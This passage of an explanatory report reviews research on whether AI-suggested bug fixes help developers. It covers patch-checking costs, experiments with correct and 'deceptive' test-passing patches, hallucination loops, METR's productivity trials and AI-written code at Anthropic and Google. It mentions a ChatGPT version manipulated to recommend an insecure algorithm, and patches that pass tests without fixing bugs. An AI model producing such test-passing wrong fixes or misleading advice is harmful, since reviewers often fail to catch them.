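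A long repair attempt can be a sign that the diagnosis is wrong. In *Failure as a Process*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) studied 1,794 runs in which agents carried out tasks through a command line. In 24% of the failed runs, the agent spent most of its remaining steps repairing the wrong cause after the run could no longer succeed. These runs accounted for 39% of the wasted steps. Successful recoveries took a median of 5 steps, compared with 12 for failed ones.

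In *The Debugging Decay Index*, Adnan and Kuhn (2025) found that most models lost 60% to 80% of their debugging effectiveness within two or three attempts, although they tested older models on short exercises. As a remedy, they proposed starting again with only the original problem. Bhati lists the best stopping rule for long agent runs as an open research question.

### Why checking can take as long as fixing

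Writing the new code is usually a small part of fixing a bug. Li and Coblenz (2026), in *A Grounded Theory of Debugging in Professional Software Engineering Practice*, watched 12 professional developers work on 17 debugging tasks, nearly all in code they worked on regularly. The table scales their average time split to a 60-minute bug.

| Activity | Share of time | Minutes out of 60 |
|---|---|---|
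| Reproducing the bug | 12% | 7 |
| Working out what is happening | 57% | 34 |
| Writing the fix | 13% | 8 |
| Checking the fix | 18% | 11 |

A model's patch saves the developer from writing the fix. If judging the patch still requires all the other work, *V* is about 52 minutes. If *G* is five minutes, the patch would need a 95% chance of being correct to break even. This is an extreme case, since reading the patch may speed up the diagnosis. The averages also come from a small group, but *What we can learn from how programmers debug their code* (2021), a survey of 102 programmers, also found that locating faults takes longer than fixing them.

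The one-line patch that skips the video site's age check is hard to reject because a reviewer first has to diagnose the missing birth dates. Patches for the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, can be just as hard to judge. *Beyond Crash-to-Patch* (2026) describes a warning in the code for HFS+, an Apple file system. The first proposed patch had 76 lines across three files. The final one had two lines, and reaching it took five versions, 32 review messages and 1,166 days. Most of those days were presumably spent waiting, so they don't measure labour, but the paper attributes the difficulty to understanding how the file system allocates its storage. Of the 4,986 kernel bugs it analysed, only 3.1% were fixed in the function that crashed, so a reviewer who reads only the code around the crash will often miss the cause.

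AI reviewers also need to look beyond the patch. In *Agentic Code Reasoning* (2026), a language model had to decide whether a patch was equivalent to a known correct one. It did well when it could explore the project and see the tests that the patch had to pass. When a library's source code was unavailable, it sometimes guessed what a function did from its name. The need for tests also limits the method, because a new bug often comes without them.

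### When checking is cheap

For some bugs, the fix is hard to find but easy to check. One of the developers whom Li and Coblenz observed spent 11 minutes on a syntax error, and the editor showed at once that the fix worked. A good reproduction test makes fixes for other bugs easy to check too. If a program crashes on a particular file, running it on that file takes seconds, and a developer can discard most failed patches without reading them. Automated fixes may then be worth trying even if few succeed. But a patch that passes still needs a closer look, because the test covers only the failure it reproduces.

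Better tools can also reduce the time it takes to check a fix. *Show Me Why It's Correct* (2025) tested iFix, a tool that runs several candidate patches and shows how variable values differ between them. All 28 participants picked the correct patch, and they finished in about a third less time than without the tool. This task was easier than deciding whether a single patch is correct, because the set always contained a correct one.

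A wrong patch may also help the developer find the fault. Ye and colleagues found that 95% of the failed attempts that edited a source file had edited one that the real fix changes. Where the fix involved a function, about three quarters of these attempts had also changed the right one. The projects were small and most fixes changed a single file, so the right file was easier to find than it would be in a large system. The other 81 of the 181 failed attempts edited no source file, so they gave no such clue.

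To include this in the calculation, let *r* be the share of the remaining work that a rejected patch saves. With a perfect check, using the model then pays if

**G + V < [p + (1 − p)r]S**

For the 60-minute bug with *p* = 0.35, the limit on checking time rises from 21 minutes to about 31 if a rejected patch still saves the developer a quarter of the work. If the rejected patch misleads the developer and adds a quarter to the work, as can happen in a hallucination loop, the limit falls to about 11 minutes.

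### Errors that add up

Wrong fixes that get past checking stay in the program and accumulate. Meyer illustrates this with a system of 1,000 parts, each 99.9% likely to be correct, which has a 37% chance of being correct as a whole. The formula comes from Dijkstra (1969), who wrote in *Notes on Structured Programming* that if each of *N* components is correct with probability *p*, the chance that the whole program is correct is "something like" *p* to the power *N*.

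The same formula applies to patches. In the example with a miss rate of 2%, half of all patches are correct and 1% are wrong but accepted, so about 2% of accepted patches are wrong. If a team merges 50 accepted patches, the chance that all are correct is again about 37%.

Meyer states that the calculation assumes independence, meaning that an error in one part doesn't change the chance of an error in another. Errors with a shared cause break this assumption. If the 1,000 parts fail only in groups of ten, there are 100 chances for something to go wrong, and the whole system has a 90% chance of being correct. If errors never occur together, every system could contain exactly one faulty part, and none would be correct. An average error rate therefore doesn't determine how many systems are free of errors.

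The effort of checking also depends on how a program is structured. A commentator on Dijkstra's work, egdaylight, points out that the formula is based on the pessimistic assumption that any component can interact with any other. Dijkstra wanted programmers to organise programs so that they could show the whole was correct by reasoning about its parts. He did not think testing from the outside could show this. His example was a circuit that multiplies two 27-bit numbers. Trying every pair would take more than 10,000 years, even at tens of microseconds per multiplication.

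An agent's steps are even less like independent parts that must all be right. In the study by Zhao and colleagues, 71% of successful runs contained at least one error that the agent recovered from. Multiplying each step's chance of success would have counted all of those runs as failures.

The other assumption is that a system with any fault is a failure. With independent errors, the 1,000-part system has a 37% chance of no faulty parts, a 37% chance of exactly one and a 26% chance of more. Whether a single faulty part is acceptable depends on what that part does. Meyer argues that professional software either works or is useless, but he exempts casual programs, such as a demo whose presenter can avoid the inputs that crash it. The calculation accounts for this difference through *D*, which might be a few minutes for a demo and far more than ten hours for a payment system.

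Fixes written by people fail too. In 9 of the 17 tasks that Li and Coblenz observed, the developer went back to diagnosing the bug after testing a first fix. Testing caught those mistakes, but others get through, such as the incomplete path check that stayed in plexus-utils for more than nine years. Meyer accepts that AI is useful if it makes fewer such mistakes than a programmer would.

The calculation so far has assumed that the developer's own fix is always correct, which favours fixing the bug by hand. Suppose instead that 5% of those fixes are wrong and go unnoticed, and that each of these also adds 600 minutes. The expected time to fix the bug by hand rises from 60 minutes to 90. The developer's fixes after a rejected patch carry the same risk, so the expected time with the model is now about 70 minutes at a miss rate of 2% and 116 at 20%. The break-even miss rate rises from 3.7% to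 almost 10%.

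## Do suggested fixes help people repair bugs in experiments?

In controlled experiments, a correct suggested patch helps people repair a bug, but a wrong one that passes the tests often ends up in their final solution. Whether suggestions are worth using depends on how often wrong patches get through checking, and these experiments measure how often people let them through. The experiments before 2025 used repair tools that predate language models, so they are evidence about how people check patches, not about how good patches are now.

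### One suggestion, right or wrong

In *Automatically Generated Patches as Debugging Aids*, Tao, Kim and colleagues (2014) gave five real Java bugs to 44 graduate students, 28 software engineers and 23 workers from a crowdsourcing site. For each bug, a participant received either the name of the faulty function or one of two patches from repair tools. Both patches passed the tests, but developers and students in an earlier survey had rated one more acceptable.

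When participants had only the function's name, 48% of the patches they submitted were correct, compared with 71% when they had the better suggested patch and 33% when they had the worse one. The increase was statistically significant, but the decrease could be due to chance. Average times for the three groups were between 14.7 and 17.3 minutes and did not differ significantly by type of hint.

The better patches helped most with the hardest bug, which required adding a condition five lines above the line that crashed. 70% of the submitted solutions were correct with the better patch, and none were correct without it. On the easiest bug, which needed only a routine check for a missing value, people who were given just the function's name did best.

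However, the better patch repaired only three of the five bugs, according to Cambronero, Shen and colleagues (2019) in *Characterizing Developer Use of Automatically Generated Patches*.

Eladawy, Le Goues and Brun (2024), in *Automated Program Repair, What Is It Good For?*, tested correct and incorrect suggestions separately. They recruited 40 computer science students with a median of six years' programming experience and used nine bugs from real Java projects. Each participant worked on four bugs for about 30 minutes each. One bug came with no suggestion, and the other three each came with a different kind of suggestion, which was either a correct patch from a repair tool, the developers' own patch, or a "deceptive" patch that passed all the project's tests but did not repair the bug. Participants did not know which kind they had, but the researchers warned them that passing the tests does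 not prove a bug is fixed.

| Suggestion | Correct patch | Wrong patch that passes the tests | Patch that fails the tests | No patch | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15 | 6 | 4 | 15 | 24.9 minutes |
| Deceptive | 8 | 27 | 2 | 3 | 23.5 minutes |
| Correct, from a tool | 44 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 19.6 minutes |
| Correct, from the developers | 39 | 4 | 0 | 1 | 16.6 minutes |

The last two rows add up to more than 40 because both include the nine sessions on one bug for which the tool's patch and the developers' patch were identical.

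In the paper's experiment, the share of sessions that ended with a correct patch rose from 38% to 98% when a tool gave a correct suggestion. With a deceptive suggestion, the share was 20%, although the drop from 38% could be due to chance. The paper reports the benefit of a correct suggestion as a 14,000% increase in success, but that figure is an estimated change in the odds, which makes the effect look larger than it was.

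The increase in wrong patches is much clearer. Without a suggestion, 15 sessions ended with no patch, and the project's tests would still have revealed those bugs. With a deceptive suggestion, three sessions ended without a patch, but 27 produced a wrong patch that would pass those tests.

The overall effect therefore depends on how many suggestions are correct. At the rates in this experiment, people repair more bugs with suggestions than without if at least 23% of the suggestions are correct. But they also submit more wrong patches that pass the tests, unless at least 78% are correct. Eladawy and colleagues cite a figure from Facebook, where developers judged 48% of the patches from the tool SapFix to be correct. If 48% of suggestions were correct, participants would repair 57% of bugs instead of 38%, but 35% of sessions would end in a wrong patch that passes the tests, up from 15%.

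### Recognising a wrong patch

Many participants in this experiment sensed that something was wrong with the deceptive patches. The average rating for these patches was 6.05 out of 10, compared with 8.75 for the tools' correct patches. One participant wrote that a patch was "treating symptoms rather than disease". But most of those who noticed the lower quality still submitted the bad fix.

Participants' explanations of the bugs suggest why. They failed to show that they understood the bug in 75% of the sessions with a deceptive suggestion and 30% of those with a correct one. When they didn't understand the bug, they submitted the suggestion about three quarters of the time, whether it was deceptive or correct. A correct patch can also teach someone what the bug is, which may partly explain the difference in understanding.

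An early piece of information can pull later judgements towards it, an effect psychologists call anchoring. Warnings don't necessarily prevent it. *Helpful or Harmful?* (Biolo, Tezza and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which 76 participants used a version of ChatGPT manipulated to recommend an insecure algorithm. Neither warnings nor changes to the prompts overcame the participants' reliance on it.

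Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *Program Repair*, asked people whether suggested patches were correct. Twenty graduate students worked on eight real Java bugs, usually with a report from one of three repair tools or a list of suspicious lines. They recognized correct patches as correct in 21 of 23 cases, but recognized incorrect patches as incorrect in only 5 of 21. They spent an average of 10.3 minutes on incorrect patches and 7.3 minutes on correct ones.

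These participants missed 76% of the incorrect patches and rejected 9% of the correct ones. That miss rate is near the top of the range for the Claude models that reviewed Django patches in Shen and colleagues' study. The two studies used different patches and defined correctness differently, so the comparison does not show whether people or models are better reviewers. Still, a 76% miss rate shows that human approval can be a weak safeguard.

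Wrong suggestions also led to wrong solutions. When people received a correct suggestion, 90% of the patches they submitted were correct (28 of 31), compared with 23% when the suggestion was incorrect. When the tool had found no patch and the report only listed what it had tried, 73% of solutions were correct (11 of 15), about the same as for people who received only the suspicious lines. In this small sample, a report without a patch was much less harmful than a report with a wrong patch.

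### Choosing among several patches

A tool that offers several patches instead of one is more likely to include a correct one. Cambronero and colleagues tested this approach with 12 doctoral students at MIT and two bugs, one in the image library libtiff and one in the programming language PHP. They told every participant which line was faulty and also gave half of them five patches for each bug, all of which changed that line and passed the tests. One of the five was correct, but the participants did not know this.

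The two groups produced about the same number of correct repairs and took about as long to submit a first one, although the researchers had expected the patches to help. Screen recordings showed that participants spent 21% of their time looking at the patches and most of the rest on the original code, the tests and the background information. Seven of the 12 solutions from people with patches were unchanged supplied patches, and most people who used a supplied patch chose a wrong one.

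The participants paid least attention to patches that made large changes to the program's behaviour. The PHP bug was in a function that compares two pieces of text, where one step wrongly shortened a length. The developers had deleted this step. The correct suggestion had the same effect, but it looked odd:

```c
if ((len > s1_len - offset) && !(1)) {
    len = s1_len - offset;
}
```

In C, `1` counts as true and `!` reverses it, so the added condition is always false and the line inside the braces never runs. One of the wrong patches added `!(ht == 4)` instead, which looks like a deliberate exception for a special case. Participants spent only about 3% of their time on the patches that disabled a whole step. The researchers call this "code anchoring" because participants stayed close to the existing program, which in this case led them away from the correct patch.

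Liang, Ji and colleagues (2021), in *Interactive Patch Filtering as Debugging Aid*, built InPaFer, a tool that helps people discard wrong patches several at a time. It runs every candidate patch in advance and finds differences in how the patched programs behave. It then shows the developer yes-or-no questions about what the program should do.

One of the bugs was in code that calculates the variance, a measure of how spread out values are, for part of a list. The program added up weights for the whole list instead of the chosen part, and the correct patch changed the loop that did this. Two wrong patches changed an earlier check that made the program return zero when there was only one value. One of them changed `length == 1` to `length == 5`, so the program returned zero for any five values, which was enough to pass the tests. InPaFer can ask the developer whether the line that returns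 zero should run in the failing test. If the developer answers no, the tool removes both wrong patches.

The researchers tested InPaFer with 30 students and four bugs, allowing up to 30 minutes for each bug. Ten students worked on each bug under each condition. The table shows how many repaired it.

| Bug | Patches supplied | Correct patches among them | Repaired without patches | Repaired with patches | Repaired with patches and InPaFer |
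|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chart9 | 26 | 4 | 1 | 9 | 10 |
| Math41 | 48 | 1 | 8 | 6 | 10 |
| Lang14 | 8 | 0 | 5 | 8 | 10 |
| Lang22 | 24 | 0 | 10 | 5 | 9 |
| Total out of 40 | | | 24 | 28 | 39 |

Incorrect patches helped people repair one bug and hindered them on another. For Lang14, the patches contained part of the right code, including a function the real fix needed, and more people repaired the bug than without patches. For Lang22, the patches contained meaningless code, and half as many people succeeded as without them. With InPaFer, participants took 25% less time on average than without patches, and many said answering its questions helped them understand the bug.

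InPaFer can't separate patches that behave the same way on the failing test. In a simulation with 88 bugs where every question was answered correctly, its questions removed every wrong patch for 42 bugs and none for 21. A developer who answers a question wrongly can also discard the correct patch.

### A language model and a program prover

In *Do AI models help produce verified bug fixes?*, Huang, Mustafin and colleagues (2025) gave participants a language model and a program prover called AutoProof, which checks code much more strictly than tests do. The participants worked in Eiffel, a programming language that lets code include contracts, which are precise statements of what each function must do. AutoProof tries to prove mathematically that the code meets its contracts for every permitted input, without running it.

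For example, a contract for depositing money can require a positive amount and guarantee that the new balance will equal the old balance plus that amount. If the code subtracts the amount by mistake, the prover reports that it can't verify this guarantee. One bug in the experiment was in a 24-hour clock. The contract required the hour to stay below 24, but the function for setting the hour accepted 24.

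The researchers invited volunteers to a study of "program verification" without mentioning AI, and randomly assigned 29 people to two groups. Four people in the AI group did not take part, which left 10 who could consult GPT-4o mini, a small language model from 2024, and 15 who could not. Each person had up to two hours to repair nine buggy programs. Both groups could read AutoProof's tutorial but could not use a search engine. The researchers watched about 50 hours of screen recordings to see how people worked.

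The group without the model did better. Its median, lowest and highest numbers of solved tasks were all higher, and its members submitted fewer incorrect solutions. The model seemed to save some time on the easier tasks and on one of the two hardest, but nobody who had it solved the hardest task.

Half of the AI group never pasted any code from the model, and pasted code became part of a final solution only once, so blind copying does not explain this result. People sent the model an average of 2.8 messages for tasks they solved and 3.6 for tasks they did not. The researchers attribute much of the wasted time to wrong advice that people kept trying to make work.

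### Hallucination loops and noisy solutions

The recordings show programmers caught in hallucination loops. After the prover rejected the model's proposed change, they kept the model's explanation of the bug and continued to adjust the change, but the prover rejected each new version.

These loops typically occurred on the two hardest tasks. In one, a program had to find the first occurrence of a value in a sorted list by repeatedly narrowing the range it searched. When the value was smaller than the middle item, the program failed to narrow the range and could search forever. Even after several rounds on tasks like this, participants usually did not understand why the model's code failed.

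Sometimes people made small changes to the model's code and ran the prover after each one, without a clear reason to expect any of the changes to work. Huang and colleagues call this "timidity".

The prover's strict checking kept participants from mistaking a wrong fix for a verified one, but it could not reveal that they were pursuing the wrong cause.

A related problem is the "noisy solution", in which the model's answer contains the right fix mixed with unhelpful suggestions. On the hardest task, one participant gave the model the buggy code and received a list of supposed problems, some irrelevant, with several possible fixes. The participant tried the fixes one by one but gave up before reaching the correct one. The researchers observed that the model often presented useful and useless suggestions together without indicating which were more likely to work.

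They recommend giving the model both the code and the prover's output, asking for a list of the exact changes, and understanding each change before trying it. The most successful participants worked roughly this way, but they may have been better programmers, so the experiment does not show that the method caused their success.

### Novices and experts

In the same experiment, people with less than five years of programming experience did much better with the model than without it. More experienced programmers did worse with it, though the difference was smaller. People who knew Eiffel well also seemed to benefit from the model. Huang and colleagues suggest that these people could quickly pick out useful advice and ignore the rest. Experienced programmers sent the model an average of 4.9 messages over the whole session, and inexperienced ones sent 25.

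The researchers conclude that novices can benefit from suggested fixes on simple bugs but are at serious risk of hallucination loops on harder ones. This is plausible, but the study had only ten participants, so each experience group contained only a few people.

Larger experiments have produced conflicting results on whether experience matters. Tao and colleagues found that participants with above-average Java experience produced correct patches 60% of the time when given only the function's name, 76% with the better suggestion and 45% with the worse one. Those with less experience improved from 44% to 74% with the better suggestion, which almost closed the gap. Eladawy and colleagues found no evidence that experience helped people recognise deceptive patches, repair more bugs or work faster.

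Familiarity with the code may matter more than years of experience. The participants in these experiments generally worked on code they had not written and did not know. A maintainer who knows why a function exists may immediately reject a wrong patch that an equally experienced developer new to the project may have no reason to doubt. Tao and colleagues deliberately avoided recruiting people who knew the projects, and say that their results may not apply to such developers.

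Huang and colleagues' results have other limits. The sample was so small that the researchers did no statistical tests. They did not balance the groups by experience, and all four people who dropped out were in the AI group. Eiffel is a rare language, so GPT-4o mini was probably trained on little Eiffel code, and a current model would probably give better advice. The experiment is good evidence that hallucination loops happen, but it doesn't show how often they happen now.

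### Reviewing the output of newer models

Biolo and colleagues have so far published only a pilot, in which eight doctoral students repaired security vulnerabilities in Python programs with and without GPT-4o mini. The students could run some of the tests, and hidden tests then checked the finished patches against other attacks. The team is preparing a larger experiment with 60 freelance developers and a choice of models that includes Claude Haiku 4.5.

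Sessions averaged 13.8 minutes with the model and 15.6 without it, but many reached the 20-minute limit. Of the 16 attempts in each condition, eight produced a secure, working program with the model and seven without it. Two patches written without the model passed the ordinary tests but left the program insecure, and none written with it did. The researchers had expected more such patches with the model, but these numbers are far too small to settle the question. Participants also reported trusting the model's output with little checking.

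Kaufman, Murali and colleagues (2026), in *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, tested a related skill with 86 Python programmers. An assertion is a line of code that states what must be true at a certain point and stops the program if it is false. Developers could use assertions to check generated code without reading all of it, but only if the assertions themselves are right. Here is one that the researchers used:

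```python
assert ret == sorted([value for value in l1
                      if value in l2 and ret.count(value) == 1])
```

The assertion is meant to check a function that returns the items two lists have in common, without duplicates. For the lists `[1, 1, 2]` and `[1, 4]`, the correct result is `[1]`. But the assertion goes through the first list item by item and builds `[1, 1]`, so it fails on the correct result.

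Participants were right about 74% of correct assertions but only 49% of incorrect ones, which is no better than guessing. Their confidence was about 4 out of 5 in both cases. Plain-English explanations did not improve their judgments overall. Poor explanations led to lower accuracy than good ones, and raised confidence from 3.99 with no explanation to 4.25. This matters for patches because agents usually submit them with a written explanation. However, the assertions came from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and judging an assertion is a different task from reviewing a patch.

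Reviewers say they are more careful with code from AI. In *Plausible Is Not Enough*, Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) surveyed 239 practitioners, and 65% said they initially trusted pull requests by AI less than those by people. If doubts remained, 44% said they would block a pull request by AI, compared with 19% for one by a person.

Experiments that change only the label give less consistent results. Rahman and colleagues cite a study in which 385 developers decided whether to accept code changes labeled as written by a person or by AI. The label had no clear effect, but participants accepted more incorrect changes when the code was complex. *Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases* (2026) also finds that disclosing AI use did not bias reviewers' ratings, although the author's job title did. But in a smaller study, where 28 students had to repair code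 rather than just approve it, those who knew the code came from a language model checked it more and repaired it better.

Suggested patches can also slow reviewers down. *AI-Assisted Fixes to Code Review Comments at Scale* (2025) describes a randomised trial in which AI wrote patches in response to reviewers' comments. Reviewers who could see the patches spent 5.5% longer looking at the code because they felt responsible for also checking the patch. The slowdown disappeared when the system collapsed the patch for reviewers and showed it in full only to the code's author. This left the checking to the author, who has to decide whether to use the patch anyway.

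### Why the results differ

The correctness of the suggestions explains much of the difference between experiments, but the information given to the comparison group also matters. A patch shows where a bug might be as well as how to fix it. Cambronero and colleagues told every participant which line was faulty, so their patches could help only with the repair itself. In the experiment by Eladawy and colleagues, participants without a suggestion had failing tests that led them to the right function, but they still had to find the fault inside it.

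A second experiment with InPaFer shows how much the location can matter. Twenty students and professional developers worked on the same four bugs, either with InPaFer and its patches or with a ranked list of suspicious lines. For two of the bugs, the faulty line was first or second on the list, and the groups took about the same time. For the other two, it was 13th and 18th, and people with InPaFer were 34% faster. Overall, people with InPaFer repaired the bug in 37 of 40 sessions, compared with 27 of 40 for people with the list.

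Several patches are useful only if people can tell them apart. The participants at MIT compared theirs by opening files side by side or switching between them. Everyone who used iFix to compare patches picked the correct one. InPaFer, like iFix, draws attention to what the patches do. These studies used different bugs and participants, but the results suggest that a tool for comparing patches can matter more than the number of patches.

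The experiments also differ in how participants could check an answer. In most of them, every suggestion passed the available tests, so rerunning the tests could not separate correct fixes from wrong ones, and people had to rely on their own understanding. Huang and colleagues provided a check that reliably showed whether an answer was correct, but their model often gave poor advice. None of these experiments paired such a check with a current model, so they do not show how much a current model would help people who can reliably reject its mistakes.

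## Does AI assistance speed up or slow down working developers?

In a randomised trial that METR ran in early 2025, experienced developers took 19% longer to complete tasks when they could use AI. In a second trial, which began that August, tasks took less time with AI, but METR considers its estimates of the speedup unreliable and probably too low. In both trials, developers worked on their own projects, whereas most participants in the experiments with supplied patches worked on code they didn't know. Neither trial tested the models of late 2026. Most of the newer evidence comes from AI companies and surveys, and it covers how much code AI writes and how much developers trust it.

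### METR's early-2025 trial

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with 16 developers who had worked on their open-source projects for an average of five years. The projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code and had strict standards for contributions. Each developer listed real tasks, such as bug reports and feature requests, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin toss then decided whether the developer could use AI on each task. When AI was allowed, developers could use any tool or none, and most used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

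One of the tasks concerned a JavaScript library that splits text into sentences. It treated each extra exclamation mark in "HAPPY BIRTHDAY!!!" as a separate sentence. The developer expected the fix to take an hour without AI and 45 minutes with it. The coin toss assigned the task to be done without AI, and the fix took 24 minutes.

The developers completed 246 tasks, 136 with AI available and 110 without. By chance, the tasks with AI were slightly harder. Developers had expected them to take an average of 116 minutes without AI, compared with 106 minutes for the others. A direct comparison shows that the tasks with AI took 34% longer, but part of that difference comes from their difficulty. To allow for this, the researchers fitted an equation to the data:

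**log T = α + β × A + δ × log F**

*T* is the time a task took, *F* is the developer's forecast of the time without AI, and *A* is 1 if the developer could use AI and 0 otherwise. For tasks with the same forecast, *e*^β is the ratio of the time with AI to the time without it. This ratio was 1.19, so a task that takes 100 minutes without AI would take about 119 with it.

The confidence interval for the slowdown runs from +2% to +39%, and it is somewhat wider under a method that also accounts for the choice of developers. A slowdown is therefore likely, but its size is uncertain. The developers timed their own work, which could have biased the result, but screen recordings of the same tasks gave almost the same figure (25% instead of 24%).

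Before the tasks, the developers forecast that AI would cut their time by 24%. After the study, they estimated the reduction at 20%. Outside experts were even further off. Economists predicted a 39% reduction, and machine learning researchers predicted 38%.

### Did checking cause the slowdown?

Checking the AI's output took up part of the extra time, but probably not all of it. The researchers labelled what developers were doing in screen recordings, to within about ten seconds. In the 44 usable recordings of tasks with AI, developers spent about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up its output and about 4% waiting for it. For a task that took 119 minutes with AI and 100 without, that is about 11 minutes of review and 5 minutes of waiting. Without the review, the task would still have taken 108 minutes with AI.

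Developers may have spent more than 9% of their time checking AI output. The researchers labelled testing and debugging separately, so that figure may leave out time spent running a model's code to see whether it worked. Developers also accepted fewer than 44% of the changes that Cursor generated, and they still had to request and read the ones they rejected. One developer spent at least an hour using AI to try to solve an issue before discarding all the changes and solving it by hand. All the developers also said they had to modify AI-generated code, and 56% said they often had to make major changes.

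The acceptance rate can't replace *p*, the chance of a correct patch, in the break-even rule, because a task can involve many suggestions, and a developer may accept a suggestion and then rewrite half of it.

Becker and colleagues considered 21 possible explanations for the slowdown and found evidence for five:

- The developers were too optimistic about AI.
- They knew their projects very well.
- The projects were large and complex.
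- The AI's output was often unreliable.
- The AI lacked knowledge about the projects that nobody had written down.

The researchers caution that this evidence is only suggestive, because the trial was too small to test each explanation separately.

The developers' familiarity with the code fits the break-even rule because it lowers *S*, the time needed to solve the bug directly, which leaves less time for prompting and checking. In the trial, the slowdown was larger on kinds of task that the developers already knew well. But one developer who had never worked with Git hooks, which are scripts that run automatically at certain points when someone saves or shares code, estimated that the task would have taken three more hours without AI.

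Optimism helps explain why developers kept using a tool that slowed them down, even though they were free to stop. Applying the break-even rule requires estimating how much time AI takes, and these developers misjudged its effect on completion time by 39 percentage points. Some also found working with AI less tiring, which may be why 69% continued to use Cursor after the study.

The 19% therefore doesn't measure the time spent on verification, and it isn't an estimate for bug fixes alone, because the tasks also included new features and other work. It also excludes the time reviewers spent on the pull requests. After review, developers spent an average of 15 minutes on changes when they had used AI and 9 minutes when they had not, a difference that could be due to chance.

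### The second trial

METR (2026) started its second trial in August 2025, when many developers were switching to agents such as Claude Code and Codex. The 57 participants, including 10 from the first trial, worked on more than 800 tasks in total. The table shows how AI changed the time a task took.

| Developers | Estimated change | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| All 16, early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
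| 10 of the same developers, second trial | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| 47 new developers, second trial | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both new intervals include zero, so these results don't rule out a small slowdown. For the returning developers, the new interval overlaps the old one only between +2% and +9%, so chance is unlikely to explain the whole change. But the trials differed in other ways besides better AI. For example, METR had cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably affected who took part.

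METR thinks AI saved more time than these figures suggest, because the people and tasks that benefited most were often missing from the study. More developers than before declined to join because they didn't want to do half of their work without AI. Among those who joined, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 hours without it.

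In a hypothetical example, a developer has ten tasks that would each take 100 minutes without AI. With AI, six would take 95 minutes each and four would take 40 minutes each, saving 270 of the 1,000 minutes, or 27%. If the developer submits only the six 95-minute tasks, the trial will show a saving of 5%.

Some developers also left tasks unfinished when they couldn't use AI, and one finished none of them. If the unfinished tasks were the longest, the measured average time without AI was too low, again hiding some of AI's benefit.

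Other problems make the results harder to interpret without clearly biasing them in either direction. Developers who worked on something else while an agent ran struggled to say how long each task had taken. Some said the quality of their code, or the number of tests they wrote, depended on whether they had AI. Others said agents had changed which tasks they took on. If a developer now does more of the small jobs that agents are good at, a large time saving there may be worth less than the same saving on more important work.

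METR has described the same data with different degrees of confidence. In the February update, it called them "only very weak evidence" for the size of the improvement. Its *Progress Report* (2026) says the data suggest that newer models "cause material acceleration". METR's interviews and the selection effects suggest that AI had begun to save these developers time by early 2026, but neither shows how much.

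The organisation is considering other designs. One would have each developer use AI for either all of their tasks or none, so that nobody could hold back individual tasks, but even more people might then refuse to take part. Another would give everyone the same tasks, which would make the two groups easier to compare, but the tasks would be less like the developers' normal work.

### Results from other settings

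Studies with set tasks tend to find larger benefits. *How Do Developers Interact with AI?* (2026) compared 62 people who used AI with 14 who did not, on Python and Java database tasks with a 25-minute limit. The AI group completed more of every subtask, although many still struggled to get the code to work correctly. The AI group also rated the work as slightly more mentally demanding. Becker and colleagues cite an older experiment in which AI made people 56% faster at writing a basic web server. Models' training data includes many such servers, and participants had automatic tests that showed when they had finished.

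These results are compatible with METR's first trial. A person new to a task has more to gain from a suggestion than someone who has worked on the same code for five years, and a short exercise with ready-made tests is easy to check. Bugs in large, mature projects are usually handled by developers who already know the code, and the fixes are usually harder to check.

*Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI-assisted programming, reports data on 22,000 developers in 4,000 teams from Faros AI, a company that sells software for measuring the work of engineering teams. By May 2026, individual developers were still getting more done with AI, but review time, bugs per developer and incidents per pull request had all grown several times faster than their output. Bugs per developer could have risen simply because each developer was producing more code. A larger number of pull requests can't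 by itself explain the rise in incidents per pull request, though larger pull requests could.

Faros did not assign AI to teams at random, so something else may have caused part of the increase. Its figures still suggest extra work that METR's trials could miss. If AI saves the author an hour but adds an hour to a colleague's review, a study that times only the author will record a gain.

### Code written by AI at Anthropic and Google

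AI companies now report that their own models write most of their code. Anthropic said in a securities filing that Claude wrote more than 90% of the company's code contributions in September 2026, according to Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September*. Daily code contributions per engineer were more than 45 times the 2024 level. Anthropic sells Claude as a coding tool and prepared the filing for investors, so it has an interest in impressive figures. Even if the figures are accurate, they don't show how much of the code was correct or how long people spent checking it.

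METR examined a different question at Anthropic, how quickly the company's models were improving. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's staff spent eleven weeks there, conducted about 15 interviews and reviewed internal data. They estimated that the models' scores on an index of benchmarks had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with an interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The figure was 1.4 when they included other developers' models. They guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration.

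Outsiders can't check most of the reasoning behind these conclusions. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help competitors.

If the figures are roughly right, a more than 45-fold increase in code came with about a twofold increase in the pace of progress. The volume of code can therefore grow much faster than what the code achieves, though the gap doesn't measure the code's quality, because progress also depends on computing power and ideas. A twofold acceleration would still be a large effect, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent it from growing. The need to check the code had apparently not stopped Anthropic from using it. One reason may be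 that research code often has a low *D*, the damage from a missed error, since a faulty experiment may only need another run.

Google DeepMind was more cautious about its own work. The main findings on AI research in Google's October safety report, *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), were that the research had not sped up significantly from start to finish, and that people remained involved even where AI had automated parts of it. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* reports that AI wrote most of the company's production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute.

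This 88% and Anthropic's 90% measure different things. Anthropic counted code that Claude wrote, while Google counted changes in which a person took part. A change that an engineer requests, corrects twice and then approves could count towards both figures. Neither figure measures how long engineers spent on each change.

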